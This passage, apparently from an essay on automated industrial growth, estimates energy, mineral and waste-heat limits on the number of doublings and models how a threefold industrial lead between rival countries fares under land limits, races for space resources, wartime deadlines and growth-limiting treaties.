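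Oil runs short much earlier. Binder estimates that a fourfold expansion of the world's capital, or two doublings, would use up most of the remaining oil. Natural gas might last for a tenfold expansion, and coal for far longer. Running out of oil would slow growth but not stop it, because factories can run on electricity and chemical plants can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel.

Mineral shortages also seem unlikely to stop growth after a few doublings. Binder's lightweight solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, after only two and a half doublings, and tin at around 1,000 TW. But seawater contains plenty of iodine, and panels without caesium should be possible. In its note on the industrial explosion, Forethought also expects energy to be the final limit, because the human body is a capable worker made mostly of common elements such as carbon and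 oxygen.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can radiate into space only by getting warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

ΔT = T0 × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T0 is the present average surface temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible. If the extra energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels, five doublings would warm the planet by 0.4°C, eight by 3°C and ten by nearly 12°C. Greenhouse warming would add to these figures.

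Solar panels add less heat than fuel does, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Perfectly efficient black panels would warm the planet only 30% as much as the same energy from fuel, which would allow 1.7 more doublings, though real panels would allow fewer.

Fusion wouldn't raise the ceiling either. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, for more than 30 doublings, but that the waste heat would boil the oceans after about 14. That would happen in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, or in 14 years if it doubled every year.

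The table lists these limits in order. Balbi and Lingam use the two warming limits as thresholds. Biodiversity might collapse worldwide at 6°C, and the planet could start losing its water to space at 42°C.

| Limit | Growth from today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Most remaining oil used up | 4-fold | 2 |
| Most natural gas used up | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 33-fold | 5.1 |
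| Solar panels on all land | 330-fold | 8.4 |
| 6°C of warming from waste heat | 510-fold | 9 |
| A tenth of incoming sunlight | 1,100-fold | 10 |
| 42°C of warming from waste heat | 4,300-fold | 12 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600-fold | 13 |
| Waste heat boils the oceans | 22,000-fold | 14 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion-fold | 44 |

The number of doublings left depends on what is doubling. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of incoming sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 when they wrote, so robots could double 30 times. Power stations can't double that many times because the world already has so many. Energy is the better guide to how many doublings are left in a race between whole economies.

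### Does the limit come before the rival catches up?

By the overtaking formula, a rival that starts with a third of the leader's stock and grows 25% faster draws level when each country has 243 units. Their combined stock has then grown from 4 units to 486, or 6.9 doublings. The rival overtakes just before growth stops if people cover all the land with panels, but never overtakes if they stop at a tenth of the land.

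More generally, the combined stock has to grow by a factor of at least:

2 × R^(r ÷ (r − 1)) ÷ (R + 1)

where R is the head-start ratio and r is the rival's growth rate divided by the leader's. The next table applies this to a threefold lead, assuming that both countries stop growing at the same moment.

| Doublings of combined stock before growth stops | Growth rate the rival needs, relative to the leader's | Leader's stock relative to the rival's at the end, if the rival grows 25% faster |
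|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 times | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 times | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.36 times | 1.3 |
| 8.4 | 1.20 times | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.17 times | 0.6 |
| 13 | 1.13 times | 0.4 |

A 10% growth advantage isn't enough to overcome a threefold lead at any of these limits. After ten doublings, the leader would still be about 50% ahead. But a much larger advantage, such as when one country reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, would reverse the lead after little more than two doublings.

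Growth would probably slow gradually as the best sites filled up. If it slowed by the same proportion in both countries, the race would take longer, but the results in the table wouldn't change. They would change if the leader had to move on to poor sites while its rival still had good ones.

The limits in the first table are for the whole world. China and the United States account for a little under half of the world's manufacturing, so if no other country grew, they could double about one more time than the table shows.

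### If each country has only its own land

When two countries can use only their own land and minerals, their starting industrial stock eventually stops mattering. Both grow until their land is full, and the smaller economy keeps growing for longer.

China and the United States each have about 6% of the world's land. With the panels in Binder's estimate, either could generate roughly 370 TW. China's electricity consumption now averages 1.2 TW and America's 0.5 TW, so China has room for 8.3 doublings and America for 9.5. If both doubled every year, China would reach its limit about 15 months before America, and its 2.3-fold lead would disappear by the time America reached the same limit. Growing faster wouldn't give either country a lasting lead, because the other would eventually reach the same output.

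Countries with a lot of industry and little land would do badly. Japan has about a quarter of 1% of the world's land, which would limit it to around 15 TW, a twenty-fifth of what America could generate. It could import energy or build factories abroad, but then it would depend on whoever owned the land.

Davidson makes a similar point about technology in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world. A country that produced 90% of world output because of better technology would eventually run out of things to invent, and other countries would catch up. Its dominance would be temporary unless it used that time to take something the others couldn't get back.

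However, waste heat warms the whole planet, whichever country produces it. Warming of 6°C corresponds to about 10,000 TW of waste heat worldwide. Unless governments agree on how to divide that amount, the countries that build power stations soonest will use most of it, and the planet will already be too hot for latecomers to add their own.

### If the first to arrive keeps what it takes

Some resources have no owner because using them costs too much today. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy as the Earth does. If automated industry made these resources worth using, a country's industrial stock at that moment could permanently determine its share of them.

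In Shulman's example, a country's robots double 12 times in a year, so it ends the year with 4,096 times as many. A rival gets the same technology a year later. By then, the first country's machines could already be on the Moon and all the asteroids, and the rival would have far too little industry to remove them. The gap would last despite equal technology because there would be nothing left for the rival to claim.

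A threefold difference in initial stock hardly matters in this example, since the early starter would still be 1,365 times as large as its rival. But that result depends on a doubling time of one month. The table shows what happens with longer doubling times if the early starter begins with a third of its rival's stock, the rival doesn't grow during the first year, both then grow equally fast, and each claims resources in proportion to its stock.

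| Doubling time | Early starter's stock relative to its rival's after one year | Early starter's share of unclaimed resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,365 | 99.9% |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 84% |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 57% |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 40% |
| 2 years | 0.47 | 32% |

At the best-supported doubling times of one to two years, the country with more initial stock takes most of the unclaimed resources, even though it started a year late. A large initial stock is therefore more valuable when there are unclaimed resources, because claiming them turns a lead that might have faded into a permanent one.

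Growth could still speed up to Shulman's pace of one doubling a month before anyone reaches the asteroids. If costs halve every three doublings, an economy that starts with a one-year doubling time reaches a one-month doubling time after about 11 doublings, which is roughly as many as the Earth has room for. If costs halve every five doublings, it needs about 18, which is too many. New technology that didn't depend on the scale of production could bring monthly doubling sooner.

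Davidson is unsure whether the contest would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if the others saw what was coming and resisted. In that case, expanding into space would preserve the balance of power. But Davidson thinks it plausible that arriving early brings a further advantage, and that the leader might reduce resistance by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty.

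A leader with 60% of the industrial stock has 1.5 times as much as everyone else combined. To reach 90%, it needs nine times as much, which takes about 2.6 doublings if the others don't grow. That is about 31 months if its stock doubles every year, but under three months if it doubles every month.

One way to get those extra doublings is for growth in space to be faster than growth on Earth. Suppose a country needs a certain amount of industry before it can send self-copying machines into space, and each country sends the same small number once it qualifies. The larger country gets there earlier, by the break-even delay. If stock on Earth doubles in time T and the machines in space double in time U, the larger country's lead in space is:

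R^(T ÷ U)

If stock doubles as fast in space as on Earth, a threefold lead on Earth becomes a threefold lead in space. If it doubles every year on Earth and every three months in space, the lead in space becomes 81-fold. The contest is then close to winner-takes-all, and the country with more initial stock wins. However, stock might well double more slowly in space, because machines there would lack the suppliers and repair shops that factories on Earth rely on. The lead in space would then be smaller than the lead on Earth.

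The law offers only partial protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", though Shulman describes it as making space the common heritage of all mankind. It forbids any country to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation, and it gives all states free access. A country whose machines covered an asteroid would therefore not own it. But the treaty doesn't expressly say who owns material once someone has mined it, and it sets up no force to enforce its rules. A state can also withdraw with a year's notice, long enough for 12 doublings in Shulman's example.

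### If the contest has an early deadline

A war could decide the race long before either country ran short of land or sunlight. Suppose one country starts with three times the industrial stock of the other, and war breaks out two years after automated growth begins. The table shows the ratio of the first country's stock to the second's when the war starts.

| Smaller country's doubling time | Its doublings in two years | Both grow equally | Smaller country grows 25% faster | Larger country starts a year late | Larger country doesn't grow |
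|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

(Growing half as fast for the whole two years costs the larger country exactly as much as starting a year late.)

With a five-year doubling time, the larger country can make every mistake in the table and still have more than twice the smaller country's stock. With a one-year doubling time, it can start a year late and still be 50% ahead. A one-year delay puts it behind only with a six-month doubling time.

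These figures leave out the slow start. In the transition model, America's energy output takes at least 2.4 years to double, so a two-year deadline would come before the first doubling ended. A country that started with three times as much energy would still be more than 50% ahead at the deadline, even if its own output had not grown. Machinery and metals grow much faster in those years, so the smaller country could do better in weapons than in energy if it had enough electricity to make them.

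A short deadline also reduces the value of compounding, because factories that are building more factories aren't building weapons. Suppose a country can switch all its factories between building factories and building weapons at any time, and new factories start work immediately. To have the most weapons by a fixed date, it should build only factories until 1/g years before that date, where g is its growth rate, and then build only weapons.

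- **Six-month doubling time:** the country switches to weapons with about nine months left. It ends up with 2.1 times as many as if it had built weapons for the whole two years.
- **One-year doubling time:** it switches with 17 months left and gains only 6%. A six-month construction lag would remove almost all of that gain.
- **Five-year doubling time:** 1/g is more than seven years, so the country shouldn't build any new factories. Its weapons output depends entirely on the stock it already has.

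A blockade, by contrast, may stop growth on only one side. If it cut off the larger country's ore or chips while the smaller country kept growing, the smaller country would close a threefold lead in 1.6 doublings. If it stopped the smaller country's growth instead, the lead would widen.

Governments might also agree to stop or slow growth. Shulman thinks people could reasonably prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month, since elections and negotiations can't keep up with the faster pace. At full speed, as much might change in a single term of office as in the whole Industrial Revolution. But a country that slowed down alone would fear a military threat from a rival that didn't, and Shulman sees this fear as the strongest pressure to keep growing. Shulman doubts that growth would be heavily restricted, but thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great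 powers can agree on ways to limit that fear.

The terms of such a treaty would matter as much as its date. A freeze on industrial stock would make the existing ratio between the two countries permanent, so a country with a threefold lead should want one early, while a faster-growing rival should want to wait. A common limit on growth rates would also preserve the ratio, but at a higher level of output. Equal ceilings would remove the larger country's advantage, so it would have little reason to accept them unless it expected to be overtaken.
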